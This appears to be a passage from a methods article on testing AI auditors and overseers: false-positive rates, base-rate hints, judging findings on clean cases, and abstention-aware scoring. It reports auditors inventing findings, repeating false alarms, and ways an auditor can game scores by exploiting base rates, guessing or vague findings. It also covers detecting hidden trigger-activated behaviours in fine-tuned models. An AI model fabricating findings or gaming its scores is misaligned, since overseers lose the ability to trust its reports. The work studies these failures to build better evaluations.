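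Ulesov and colleagues also changed the role that the prompt gave the main auditor. Of the 48 clean code items, it flagged none as an "auditor", 1 as a "quant reviewer", 5 as a "skeptical reviewer" and 6 as a "risk manager". It found every flawed item in the first three roles and missed two as a risk manager. The evidence for a role effect is weaker than the evidence for the prompt effect. By the same calculation as before, a difference as one-sided as 6 to 0 would arise by chance about 3 times in 100, and this was one of several comparisons.

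The study's backtests are synthetic and come from a fixed set of strategy templates, so the results may not apply to real backtests. Each kind of flaw has six items, so one miss lowers recall for that kind by 16.7 percentage points. Each audit was a single response. Ulesov and colleagues had no human results for comparison because they did not complete a planned test on 16 items. The answer labels were the eight flaws and "clean", so the study did not measure abstention.

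### Whether the prompt gives away the base rate

Half of the backtests were clean, so telling the auditor that clean cases are common gave it true information about the answer key. The false positives may have disappeared because the auditor became better at distinguishing clean backtests from flawed ones, or because it required stronger evidence before reporting anything.

Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that an auditor gives each target a suspicion score and reports a finding when the score passes a threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is how far apart the scores of flawed and clean targets are. The criterion, c, describes where the threshold lies:

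d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false-positive rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. The auditor in the 200-case example has a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5%, which gives a d′ of 1.64 and a c of 0.82. If a new prompt only raised the auditor's threshold until the false-positive rate fell to 2%, sensitivity would fall to about 34%. Better discrimination could reduce the false-positive rate without lowering sensitivity.

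Ideally, a stated base rate would change only the threshold for reporting a flaw, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a flaw by the same factor for every target and so leaves their ranking unchanged. Language models don't apply that factor exactly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether people or AI had written German texts and varied the base rate stated in the prompt. Models without assistant training reacted to the base rate less than Bayes' rule requires, and most assistant-trained models reacted more. The result suggests that an auditor told to expect clean cases could overreact and miss flaws, though the study did not test auditing.

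*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) shows why a fall in false positives needs checking against flawed cases. Three models checked solutions to maths problems, sometimes after seeing a completed audit and repair of another solution in the prompt. This context lowered false positives in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with unrelated text of similar length. The threshold moved towards leniency in all 15, but discrimination did not improve by a statistically reliable amount in any of them. The test for discrimination was less sensitive, so it may have missed small improvements. The threshold can also move towards strictness. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI overseers that saw more detail about how work had been done rejected 21 percentage points more of the correct work, while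 their detection of errors stayed above 99%.

The backtest study doesn't show whether the clean-aware prompt raised the main auditor's threshold or improved its discrimination, because the auditor found all 48 flawed code items under both that prompt and the closed one. If the flaws had been harder to find, a higher threshold would probably have caused some misses. The hint alone doesn't determine the result, since GPT-4o mini also received it and still flagged 38 clean items. The false-positive rate under the clean-aware prompt therefore applies to the combination of model and prompt, and users shouldn't expect the same rate if they leave the hint out.

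Test designers can measure the effect of the hint by running the same cases under a neutral prompt and under several stated base rates, and reporting both error rates for each prompt. The main result should come from the prompt that users will give the auditor. If that prompt states a base rate, it should be the rate users expect in practice.

### Clean cases that contain a false alarm

Real clean targets may come with mistaken warnings or suspicious comments from earlier reviewers, which an auditor may simply repeat.

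*Audit Without Verification* measured this with a simulated supply chain of six AI agents. Each agent handled one step and filed a report saying whether anything looked wrong and where it suspected the problem had started. The auditor read the reports and could name a responsible party. Even under the neutral prompt, it often blamed someone after a false alarm:

| Model running the chain | Clean episodes with a false alarm in which the auditor named a party | Defective episodes in which it named a party |
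|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 34.4% of 2,868 | 40.5% of 4,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.6% of 281 | 40.4% of 3,999 |

For the Claude chain, the auditor blamed an innocent party more often after a false alarm than it blamed anyone in defective episodes. This doesn't show that real defects made it less likely to blame someone, because the clean episodes in the table all contain an alarm, while the defective ones are not separated by whether an agent raised one. If agents stayed silent in many of the defective episodes, an auditor that only repeated alarms would produce the same pattern. The comparison with clean episodes without an alarm, where the auditor blamed nobody, is more informative.

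An experiment on defective episodes supports the view that the auditor relied on the agents' conclusions. For the GPT chain, when only the suspected origin was removed from each report, the auditor's success at finding the right step rose from 4.1% to 45.2% in cases where no agent had suspected that step, and fell from 70.5% to 55.7% in cases where an agent had.

Misleading reassurance can hide real flaws in the same way. Shah and colleagues deleted some of the replacements from a record of which standards were still in force, then gave the record to judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations from the documents alone, but only 1 of 24 when the incomplete record listed the old standards as in force. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost detections for three of the four judges, but false alarms on the decoys also returned.

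A good test includes both flawed and clean targets, with and without an earlier alarm in each group. An auditor that only repeats alarms will report a finding whenever there was an alarm, whether or not the target is flawed.

### How many clean cases are enough

An auditor that flags none of 48 clean cases may still have a substantial false-positive rate. If its true rate were 5%, it would have about a 1 in 12 chance of flagging none of them. The 95% intervals in the backtest study use the Wilson method. For x false positives among n clean cases, with p = x/n and z = 1.96, the limits are

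[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

When there are no false positives, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For 48 cases that is 3.84/51.84, or 7.4%. Other numbers of clean cases give these limits:

| Clean cases, none flagged | Upper limit of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8 | 32% |
| 48 | 7.4% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 200 | 1.9% |
| 381 | 1.0% |

The auditor in the 200-case example flags 5 of its 100 clean cases, which gives an interval of 2.2% to 11.2% for its false-positive rate. Whether that is precise enough depends partly on how rare flaws are in actual use. In *HALLMARK* (2026), some AI citation checkers caught at least 89% of the bad citations, but fewer than 3% of their findings would be correct if only 2% of citations were bad.

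Auditing the same case several times adds less information than auditing new ones. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested an auditor on 24 flawed and 8 clean models, three times each. To account for the repetition, they divide the number of audits by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of audits per case and ρ is the correlation between their results. For each flawed model, either all three audits found the planted flaw or all three missed it, so ρ was 1 and the 72 audits counted as 24. Auditing similar cases can also add less information than auditing unrelated ones. The 48 clean backtests share a fixed set of templates, so their intervals may be too narrow.

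### Adding undecidable cases

If every case is either clearly flawed or clearly clean, a test can't show whether an auditor recognises when the evidence is insufficient. *RAILS* and CliniCARE-Bench include cases where abstention is correct. A test builder can make similar cases from matched pairs by hiding the one detail that differs. In a backtest, for example, the builder could move the line that calculates the trading signal into a function the auditor can't read. The clean and flawed versions would then look identical to any auditor. Deleting the line would not work as well, because the missing calculation might itself be a flaw.

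Removing one piece of evidence doesn't make a case undecidable if other clues remain. Shah and colleagues removed every sentence in the abstracts that stated a replacement. With no record to consult, the judges still caught between 13 and 23 of the same 24 outdated citations, mostly by inferring the answer from the titles, dates and remaining abstract text. Those cases were hard but decidable, and a test that labelled them undecidable would have penalised correct answers.

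Unclear standards can also create undecidable cases by accident. For *Audit Without Verification*, a human reviewer examined 20 defective cases and found the stated facts clear in all of them, but in half it was arguable whether the problem mattered. Each of those involved a missing record. The test builder can either specify which records are essential or label such cases undecidable.

The auditor's instructions should explicitly allow abstention, and the answer format should keep it separate from no finding. By the same sample-size arithmetic as before, an auditor that correctly abstained on 30 out of 30 undecidable cases could still have an over-commitment rate of up to 11%.

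## Deciding whether a finding on a clean case is false

When test builders call a case clean, they usually mean that nobody planted a flaw in it. Real programs, papers and trained models have flaws of their own, so an auditor that reports something in a clean case may be right. The finding may be invented, true but too small to matter, or a real flaw that nobody knew about.

For *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in academic papers, including absurd phrases such as "dolphin choir", and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. In the largest test the model invented errors, reporting a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster" that appear in none of the papers. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a true but trivial finding, in which a model objected that a paper's tables use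 the abbreviation "PGS" without defining it.

Unknown flaws were common in an experiment by Selvam and Ghosh (2026), reported in *Eval-Pair Matrix*. They altered source passages so that models answering questions from them would repeat a known false claim. AI judges then checked the answers against the original passages for any factual error. An answer that avoided the planted claim counted as clean. A judge rightly flagged one such answer for crediting a lease-accounting change to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, when the passages attributed the standard to a different body. A reviewer read 25 flags on supposedly clean answers and found no definite false alarms: 22 identified real errors, 2 came from wrong labels and 1 was unclear.

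Other auditors' findings are correct much less often. Lovering and colleagues judged 136 of 196 suggestions on 50 research papers (69%) to be legitimate. In *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which describes a tool for checking manuscripts, a model judged 379 findings from an early version and rated 14% true, 60% false and 26% uncertain. Most of the false ones came from looking up references by title. These results vary too much for a standard discount to replace checking the findings.

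### The clinical-model study

Liu and Yang used a program to check their auditor's findings. They trained 8 clean models on data from real trial patients to predict either death alone or the combined outcome of death or dependency six months after a stroke. Each of 24 copies of these models had one planted flaw: a group of patients whose risk it underestimated, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or an abrupt step in risk at some age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could query a model's predictions but could not see inside it.

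The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. Across all 96 runs on clean and flawed models, it reported 1,132 problems, and a program could check 1,089 of them. Of those, 655 (60%) failed the check, while Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail.

The check measured average behaviour. To confirm a reported step, for instance, the program averaged the model's predictions over patients and tested whether they jumped by at least 0.25 log-odds at the stated point. Many reports instead described a smaller jump or a particular type of patient. After seeing the results, Liu and Yang sorted the failures into three classes:

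| Result | Reports | Share of checkable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 434 | 40% |
| Real on average, but below the size threshold | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not confirmed on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

The 15% does not directly measure how often the auditor invents findings. A report counted as "below the threshold" only if the effect was at least half as large as the auditor had stated, so some of the 164 may exaggerate a real effect. Others may hold only for the patient profile the auditor tried.

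The share also varied with the kind of problem. The program failed to find 9% of the reported steps, but 55% of the checkable claims that a risk factor worked in the wrong direction. Steps made up 81% of all reports, so the overall figure mostly reflects steps.

The auditor reported more findings on clean models than on flawed ones, averaging 17.3 per run against 10.0. The count also varied widely by model type, from 1.5 per run for logistic regressions to 22.5 for explainable boosting machines, whose predictions change in steps by construction. Model type cannot explain the gap between clean and flawed models, because every clean model had three flawed copies of the same type. A large planted flaw may have made the auditor less inclined to list small ones, though Liu and Yang did not test this. Someone who took a longer list as a sign of a worse model would, on average, have ranked the clean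 models below the flawed ones.

Reading only the first item in each list would have worked well on the flawed models, since the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. It would have been misleading on the clean models, where the auditor listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs. The first problem listed passed the check in 6 of those 21 runs and was not in the model in 11.

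### Setting a size threshold

The cut-off for what counts as a finding can include a minimum effect size, which test builders should set before they see any results. If Liu and Yang had accepted every effect that was real on average, whatever its size, the failure rate would have been 22% instead of 60%.

A useful threshold depends on how large an error the user would act on. An increase of 0.25 log-odds raises a predicted risk of 20% to about 24%, whereas a planted step of 1.0 raises it to about 40%. If a hospital would correct a model for the larger error but not the smaller one, its threshold should be between them.

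The auditor also needs to know how large a problem must be to count. Liu and Yang's prompt defined a problem as something a careful clinical reviewer would want corrected before using the model, but gave no minimum size. The check then failed reports of small effects that the prompt had not clearly excluded.

For comparison, Liu and Yang wrote an ordinary audit script that reported steps and subgroups only if they reached 0.5 log-odds. It found all 24 planted flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. This result is weak evidence of how a language model would do with the same threshold, because Liu and Yang knew the three kinds of flaw and used the same measurements in the script as in the check.

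### Asking for a list of problems

The auditor returned an empty list in only 3 of the 24 clean runs, a no-finding rate of 12.5%. The prompt asked it to "list its problems" but added that the list might be empty, whereas the early prompt in *Audit Without Verification* asserted that a problem existed. Asking for a list still encourages the auditor to put something on it, and a single minor item makes the run count as a finding. Liu and Yang tested only this wording, so their results can't show how much asking for a list contributed to the low rate.

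The no-finding rate also depends on the size threshold. Suppose a run counts as a finding only if at least one report passes the 0.25 check. Then at least 6 of the 24 clean runs contain a finding, because their first item passed, and at least 3 do not, because their lists were empty. The published figures are not enough to classify the other 15, so the no-finding rate could be anywhere from 12.5% to 75%. Asking the auditor whether any problem exceeds the threshold, and counting its answers, would measure how often it clears a sound model.

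### Checking findings on the target

The simplest check is whether what a finding reports exists. Parekh and colleagues recommend searching the source document for the exact text that the finding quotes. This check would have automatically rejected the finding about the telepathic squirrel.

Parekh and colleagues attribute the invented findings to overload, because the model recovered only 4 of 144 planted errors in the largest test. But each batch in that test held eight papers, and the model had found 15 of 21 errors in an earlier batch of seven. The model also had to fetch the papers from links, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have failed to do so. An auditor that never received its target can still return a full list of findings, so the check should also confirm that the auditor had access.

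Confirming that a quoted passage appears in a paper doesn't settle whether the passage is wrong. On one paper that Gemini audited alone, it reported six errors, none of them among the three that Parekh and colleagues had planted. The team did not ask an expert to read the paper, so we don't know whether Gemini invented the six errors or found real ones in the original. Counting them as false would assume that Gemini invented them, so they belong in a separate count of unresolved findings.

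Running the target can resolve more cases, though not all. Dong re-audited 150 programs that had passed hidden tests, and the auditor objected to 20. A model then extracted the specific inputs mentioned in each objection, and Dong ran the program and a reference solution on them. The outputs differed for 2 programs and matched for 9, while the other 9 objections yielded no usable input. Even the 11 objections that were tested remain uncertain, because the reference solution may do something the specification does not require, and an objection may be right about an input the model failed to extract.

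### Findings outside a list of known flaws

Some tests use a list of flaws that experts have already found. A finding that matches nothing on the list raises the same question as a finding on a clean case.

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* with BenchGuard, a system that uses language models to audit tasks in AI benchmarks. For each task, a model compares the instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software environment. Five models audited 50 bioinformatics tasks. Experts had revised 17 of these tasks, and their revisions gave a list of 24 known issues. Of the models' 383 findings, 272 matched none of these issues.

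Treating those 272 findings as false would mean 71% of the findings were wrong. Tu and colleagues instead call their matching rate "finding alignment", meaning agreement with the experts, because the experts could have missed something. In one task, the reference solution drops two samples that the instructions never mention. All five models reported this, but the expert revision did not.

Tu and colleagues then sorted the unmatched findings:

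| Type of unmatched finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaint about scoring with no demonstrated harm | 112 |
| Objection to a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Request to state something the environment already supplies | 44 |
| Valid clarification that would not affect scoring | 44 |
| Strong possible contradiction that would change an answer | 24 |

The valid clarifications are true but trivial, and the strong contradictions may be unknown flaws. Many of the other findings are harder to classify, because a model can describe a scientific choice accurately and be wrong only in calling it a flaw. A judge therefore has to check both whether the reported feature exists and whether it breaks the stated standard. If the feature exists but does not break the standard, the finding is still false.

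The 24 strong findings concern only five tasks, because several models reported the same problems. Counting findings instead of tasks would overstate the number of new flaws almost fivefold. Tu and colleagues checked the five by hand and still call them possible rather than confirmed. The evidence was stronger on another benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, whose authors confirmed 12 defects found through the audits. Sorting all the unmatched findings took less than an hour per benchmark, so the time required is a weak reason to skip this step.

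### Choosing and blinding the judges

Like judges that label abstentions, people who judge findings should not see the expected answer. The test builder can also mix findings from clean and flawed cases and ask two people who did not help build the auditor to judge them independently.

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used part of this procedure. Two doctoral students in security judged whether 50 findings matched known vulnerabilities, without seeing a model judge's decisions. The students agreed on all 50, and the model judge reached the same decision on 48. In the other two, the model rejected a match that the students accepted, so relying on it alone would have missed two correct detections. Deciding whether an unexpected finding is real is harder than matching a finding to a known vulnerability, and agreement on that question may be lower.

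The judges should also see some clean cases that the auditor did not flag. Otherwise they can discover unknown flaws only in cases the auditor flagged. Selvam and Ghosh's reviewer read 31 unflagged answers in the same shuffled queue as the flagged ones and found no missed errors. With a sample that small, about 10% of unflagged answers could still contain a missed error.

### Correcting the false-positive rate

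In Dong's study of scientific results, each of the 74 clean items contained a short report, a results file, a log of the run, the inputs and a program that had passed its tests. The auditor read each item four times and flagged 12 of the 74, a false-positive rate of 16% before correction.

Dong's study reviewed the 12 flags and classed 8 as correct. In 7 of these, the flagged report stated that the program had run on the inputs in a particular file, when the inputs were written into the program call. In 2 of the 8, including one of those 7, the report described a quantity as dimensionless although the code's documentation gave it a unit. The other 4 flags were based on wrong calculations or a syntax error that did not exist.

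An item with a real flaw does not belong among the clean cases, so the correction changes both parts of the fraction:

corrected false-positive rate = (flags − correct flags) / (clean cases − cases with correct flags)

= (12 − 8) / (74 − 8) = 4/66, or about 6%

A few other items had the same faults, which the auditor had not flagged. Removing those too leaves 62 to 65 clean items, depending on how many items have both faults. If all 4 wrong flags were on the remaining items, the rate is still about 6%.

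The sample is small. The 95% Wilson interval is 10% to 26% for the raw rate and 2% to 15% for the corrected one, and both are probably too narrow because the 74 items come from only 36 problems. The classification is also uncertain because AI models made every rating in Dong's study. If 2 of the 8 "correct" flags were wrong, the corrected rate would be 6 of 68, or 9%.

The size threshold affects this calculation too. Six of the 8 correct flags concern only a report naming the wrong source for its inputs, which some readers might consider trivial if the result is right. If these errors count as trivial, 72 items are clean, with wrong flags on 4 of them (5.6%) and trivial flags on 6 (8.3%). Publishing each class of flag separately lets readers apply their own threshold.

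An auditor's false-finding rate can remain high after correction. In a related study, Dong gave two auditors 140 clean data tables. The main auditor flagged 4, each time asking for fuller column descriptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 67, and in at least 48 of those it made a claim about the table, such as its number of rows, that the file contradicted. Reading the flags could reduce the main auditor's rate from 2.9% to zero, but Haiku's false-claim rate would still be at least 34%.

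Newly discovered flaws should not simply be added to the flawed group when calculating sensitivity. The auditor caught all of them, so including them would raise the figure. Tu and colleagues likewise caution that their 12 confirmed defects are a set of discoveries, not an independent test of recall. Searching every item for the newly discovered fault gives a fairer estimate. In Dong's study, 9 items wrongly described the source of their inputs, and the auditor flagged 7 of them for it.

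The auditor in the 200-case example reported findings on 5 of its 100 clean cases, a raw false-positive rate of 5%. Suppose judges decide that 2 of the findings are real flaws, 1 is true but trivial, 1 is invented and 1 is unresolved. After cases with real flaws are removed from the clean set, the rate of invented findings is 1 of 97 (1.0%) if the unresolved finding is real and 2 of 98 (2.0%) if it is invented. The trivial finding is listed separately. The gap between 5% and 1% matters most when real flaws are rare. These rates assume that the other 95 clean cases, on which the auditor abstained or reported no finding, contain no flaws. The judges would have to read a sample of those cases to check.

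## Scoring rules for auditors that may abstain

Developers tune their systems to raise the score users compare, so the choice of score affects how often auditors abstain. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of all cases on which the auditor gives the right verdict. An abstention scores zero, the same as an error, so guessing instead of abstaining can raise an auditor's accuracy but never lower it.

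The auditor in the 200-case example is right on 115 cases, an accuracy of 57.5%. If it tossed a coin on each of the 70 cases where it abstained, it would be right on about 35 of them, and its accuracy would rise to about 75%. The guesses would add no information about any target, and the auditor would miss about 20 more flaws and raise about 15 more false alarms.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a real example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

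| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it was wrong almost three times as often.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper grade mainly in this way. The tenth uses a scale from 1 to 10, on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

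### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose taking points away for errors and stating the penalty in the instructions. The instructions give a confidence target t, and the grader awards 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the auditor's best verdict has a probability p of being right, then

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

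The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t, so the auditor should give a verdict when p is above the target and abstain when it is below. A target of 0 gives no penalty, which makes the score ordinary accuracy. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For 0.75, the preprint lists a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. *Nature* published a version of the paper in April 2026, according to Ravikumar.

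An audit with only two possible verdicts, "finding" and "no finding", needs a target above 0.5. One of them always has a probability of at least 50%, so a penalty of 1 never makes abstention the better choice. A target of 0.5 can still lead to abstention when a finding must name the flaw. For example, an auditor might give a 40% chance to no flaw and 30% to each of two flaws, so no verdict reaches 50%.

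Some exams have long penalised wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the confidence target in each question's instructions and adding such targets to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. If the grader hides the target, an auditor can't know how cautious to be, because higher targets favour more cautious auditors. If the target is stated, the best policy is always to give a verdict only when confidence exceeds it. Testers can check whether an auditor does this by running the same cases at several targets. At a target of 0.9, for example, fewer than 10% of the verdicts should be wrong.

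Some evidence suggests that models respond to a stated scoring rule. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, describes a SimpleQA experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more often when the prompt offered partial credit for abstaining. The experiment also tested a cautious version of each model, which answered every question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. According to the notes, the cautious versions had higher net scores when the prompt stated the scoring and lower ones when it did not.

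A confidence target removes the reward for blind guessing, but an auditor can still exploit a low base rate. If 2% of audit targets are flawed, an auditor that always reports no finding, without inspecting anything, is right 98% of the time. With a confidence target of 0.9, a correct report earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, so this auditor averages 0.98 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.80 points per case. Its confidence is also accurate, since each audit target has a 98% chance of being clean. An auditor could also gain credit by writing findings vague enough to match many possible flaws, since Kalai and colleagues note that language-model graders sometimes mark bluffs as correct.

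### Chow's rule

The idea of abstaining below a threshold comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and in 1970 published the analysis that later writers cite for "Chow's rule". *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two classes. Suppose an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, which is less than 0.5. If p is the probability of the positive class, then the classifier should

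- choose the positive class if p > 1 − c
- choose the negative class if p < c
- reject the case otherwise.

A confidence target of t is the same rule with c = 1 − t. Compared with a correct answer, an abstention loses 1 point and an error loses 1/(1 − t) points, so the loss from an abstention is 1 − t times the loss from an error.

The classifier needs only an estimate of p that falls on the correct side of each threshold. If c is 0.2, a probability of 88% and one of 96% lead to the same decision. An estimate on the wrong side does matter. At a target of 0.8, an auditor that claims 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time will give verdicts when it should abstain, and lose an average of 0.5 points on each.

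*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) finds that separate thresholds for each class give a better trade-off between errors and rejections than Chow's rule when the probability estimates contain errors. Testers can set these thresholds using data on the auditor's past verdicts.

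### Different costs for misses and false alarms

Chow's rule for two classes, as stated above, charges the same for both kinds of error. In an audit, a missed flaw may reach users, while a false alarm may waste only an engineer's afternoon. Suppose a miss costs 20, a false alarm costs 2, and an abstention costs 1 because it sends the case to a human reviewer. Correct verdicts cost nothing. If the probability of a flaw is p, the three choices have these expected costs:

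| Auditor's choice | Expected cost | Cost at p = 2% | At p = 20% | At p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 20p | **0.40** | 4.00 | 14.00 |
| Finding | 2(1 − p) | 1.96 | 1.60 | **0.60** |
| Abstention | 1 | 1.00 | **1.00** | 1.00 |

Clearing the target has a lower expected penalty than a referral when 20p < 1, so the auditor should clear when p is below 5%. Reporting a flaw has a lower expected penalty than a referral when 2(1 − p) < 1, so the auditor should report when p is above 50%. It should abstain when p is between 5% and 50%.

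Abstention is worthwhile only if the penalty for a referral is low enough. An auditor that could not abstain would switch from clearing to reporting at a probability of about 9%, where 20p = 2(1 − p). At that point, either verdict would incur an average penalty of 1.82. If the penalty for a referral were higher than that, the auditor should never abstain.

No single confidence target can represent these costs, because a no-finding verdict needs 95% confidence and a finding needs only 50%. With a target of 0.5, the auditor would clear a system that has a 40% chance of a flaw, at an expected cost of 8. With a target of 0.95, it would refer a system that has a 90% chance of a flaw, although reporting the flaw would have an expected cost of only 0.2. The instructions can instead state both targets, 0.95 for a no-finding verdict and 0.5 for a finding. Subtracting each cost from 1 gives a score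 of 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for an abstention, −19 for a miss and −1 for a false alarm. The penalties of 19 and 1 equal t/(1 − t) at targets of 0.95 and 0.5.

The thresholds of 5% and 50% assume that the reviewer always resolves a referral correctly. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives more general formulas, in which an abstention can cost different amounts on flawed and clean cases. If M is the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm, and R₁ and R₀ the costs of referring a flawed and a clean target, the auditor should

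- clear if p < R₀ / (M − R₁ + R₀)
- report if p > 1 − R₁ / (F − R₀ + R₁).

Suppose the reviewer overlooks 10% of the flaws in referred targets, but a reported flaw is sure to get fixed. The penalty for referring a flawed target is then 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3, while the penalty for referring a clean one remains 1. The lower threshold rises only from 5% to 5.6%, but the upper one falls from 50% to 25%. The auditor should therefore report many cases that it would have referred to a perfect reviewer.

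### Comparing an auditor with constant policies

These costs allow a single score for the auditor in the 200-case example. It misses 10% of flawed targets and abstains on 40% of them, so a flawed target costs 0.10 × 20 + 0.40 × 1 = 2.40 on average. A clean target costs 0.05 × 2 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.40. If a share b of targets is flawed, the average cost per case is

2.40b + 0.40(1 − b) = 0.40 + 2b

That figure means little until one compares it with the cost of not examining the targets at all. A constant policy gives the same output every time:

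| Base rate | The auditor | Clear everything | Report everything | Abstain on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.44 | **0.40** | 1.96 | 1.00 |
| 10% | **0.60** | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 30% | **1.00** | 6.00 | 1.40 | **1.00** |
| 50% | 1.40 | 10.00 | **1.00** | **1.00** |

The auditor's average loss is lowest at a base rate of 2%, where it is 0.44 per case, but a user would do slightly better without the auditor at that rate. About 0.29 of that loss comes from sending clean targets to the reviewer. At 10%, the auditor's loss is higher, but the auditor is much more useful because its loss is 0.40 per case lower than that of the best constant policy. At 30%, it does no better than sending every case to the reviewer. It beats all three constant policies only when the base rate is between about 2.2% and 30%, and these figures exclude the cost of running it.

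A cost score should therefore come with its base rate and the scores of the constant policies. The calculation also assumes the auditor's rates on flawed and clean targets stay the same at every base rate. These rates could change if flaws in actual use are harder to find than flaws in the test, or if the auditor adjusts its thresholds to an expected base rate.

An auditor could exploit this score by learning the base rate of the test. Half the cases in the example are flawed, so reporting a flaw every time would give an average penalty of 1.00 per case, lower than the real auditor's 1.40. Test builders can remove this advantage by measuring penalties separately on flawed and clean cases, then weighting them by the base rate that users expect. If that rate is 10%, always reporting a flaw gives an average penalty of 1.80, three times the real auditor's. An auditor can also lower its penalty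 by abstaining too often if the penalty for a referral is less than the reviewer's time is worth.

### Silence and false leads

A finding that names the wrong problem in a flawed target is both a miss and a false alarm. If the penalties for the two errors add, the total is 20 + 2 = 22, compared with 20 for a miss alone and 1 for an abstention.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) counted such errors separately. They compared two methods that train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make a language model describe a behaviour it acquired in fine-tuning. The older method, Introspection Adapters, trains one adapter on many models and applies it to new ones. Their method, SAR, trains an adapter for each model from that model's fine-tuning data. They tested both on eight versions of one model. Seven had hidden behaviours,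 such as replying in French after a rare trigger, and the eighth had none.

Each method produced 500 responses per version. An AI judge sorted the responses that failed to describe the target behaviour into five groups:

- a distinctive behaviour that was wrong
- part of the right behaviour
- a claim that any chatbot might make, such as "I respond in the user's language"
- a response that performed the behaviour instead of describing it
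- incoherent text.

Kutsyk and Zieliński consider the wrong behaviours damaging because an investigator may pursue them. They write that a method that "goes silent" is "merely unhelpful".

In two of the versions, the older method almost never detected the hidden behaviour and named a wrong one in at least 99% of its responses. A score based only on detections would rate it the same as a method that returned only bland chatbot claims. Across all eight versions, wrong behaviours made up 59% of the older method's responses and 29% of SAR's. The gap may be smaller, because in the study's check on its judge, labels from independent raters put the older method's rate at 1.3 to 1.7 times SAR's instead of about twice.

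Kutsyk and Zieliński found that silence and false leads can occur at very different rates, which is a reason to score them separately. They did not offer the models an explicit option to abstain or measure how long investigators spent on false leads. False leads are plausibly more harmful than silence, but deciding how much more to penalize them would require timing investigators as they follow up reports of each kind.

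### A utility rule for many error costs

Users disagree about how much an error should cost. Ravikumar proposes a score that can show results for many costs at once. It multiplies the share of right, wrong and abstained answers by a reward for each:

U = R(right) × share right + R(wrong) × share wrong + R(abstain) × share abstained

An auditor should answer when its confidence exceeds

p* = [R(abstain) − R(wrong)] / [R(right) − R(wrong)]

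The confidence-target rule is a special case, with p* equal to t. Two sets of rewards with the same p* give the same ranking of auditors, provided a right answer earns more than an abstention and an abstention earns at least as much as an error. Ravikumar therefore recommends publishing scores over a range of p*, so that users can find the ranking that fits how much errors and abstentions would harm them.

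To illustrate, Ravikumar re-scored published SimpleQA results for eight models. Three of them are shown here, with U multiplied by 100:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | U at p* = 0.5 | U at p* = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
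| Always abstain | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

A model scores higher than a policy of always abstaining only if its accuracy on the questions it attempts is higher than p*. The best of the eight models reached 47.0%, so always abstaining beats all of them whether p* is 0.5 or 0.67. Raising p* from 0.5 to 0.67 moves o1-preview from first to fifth on utility and Claude 3 Sonnet from fourth to first. GPT-4o was second on accuracy but sixth on utility at both values.

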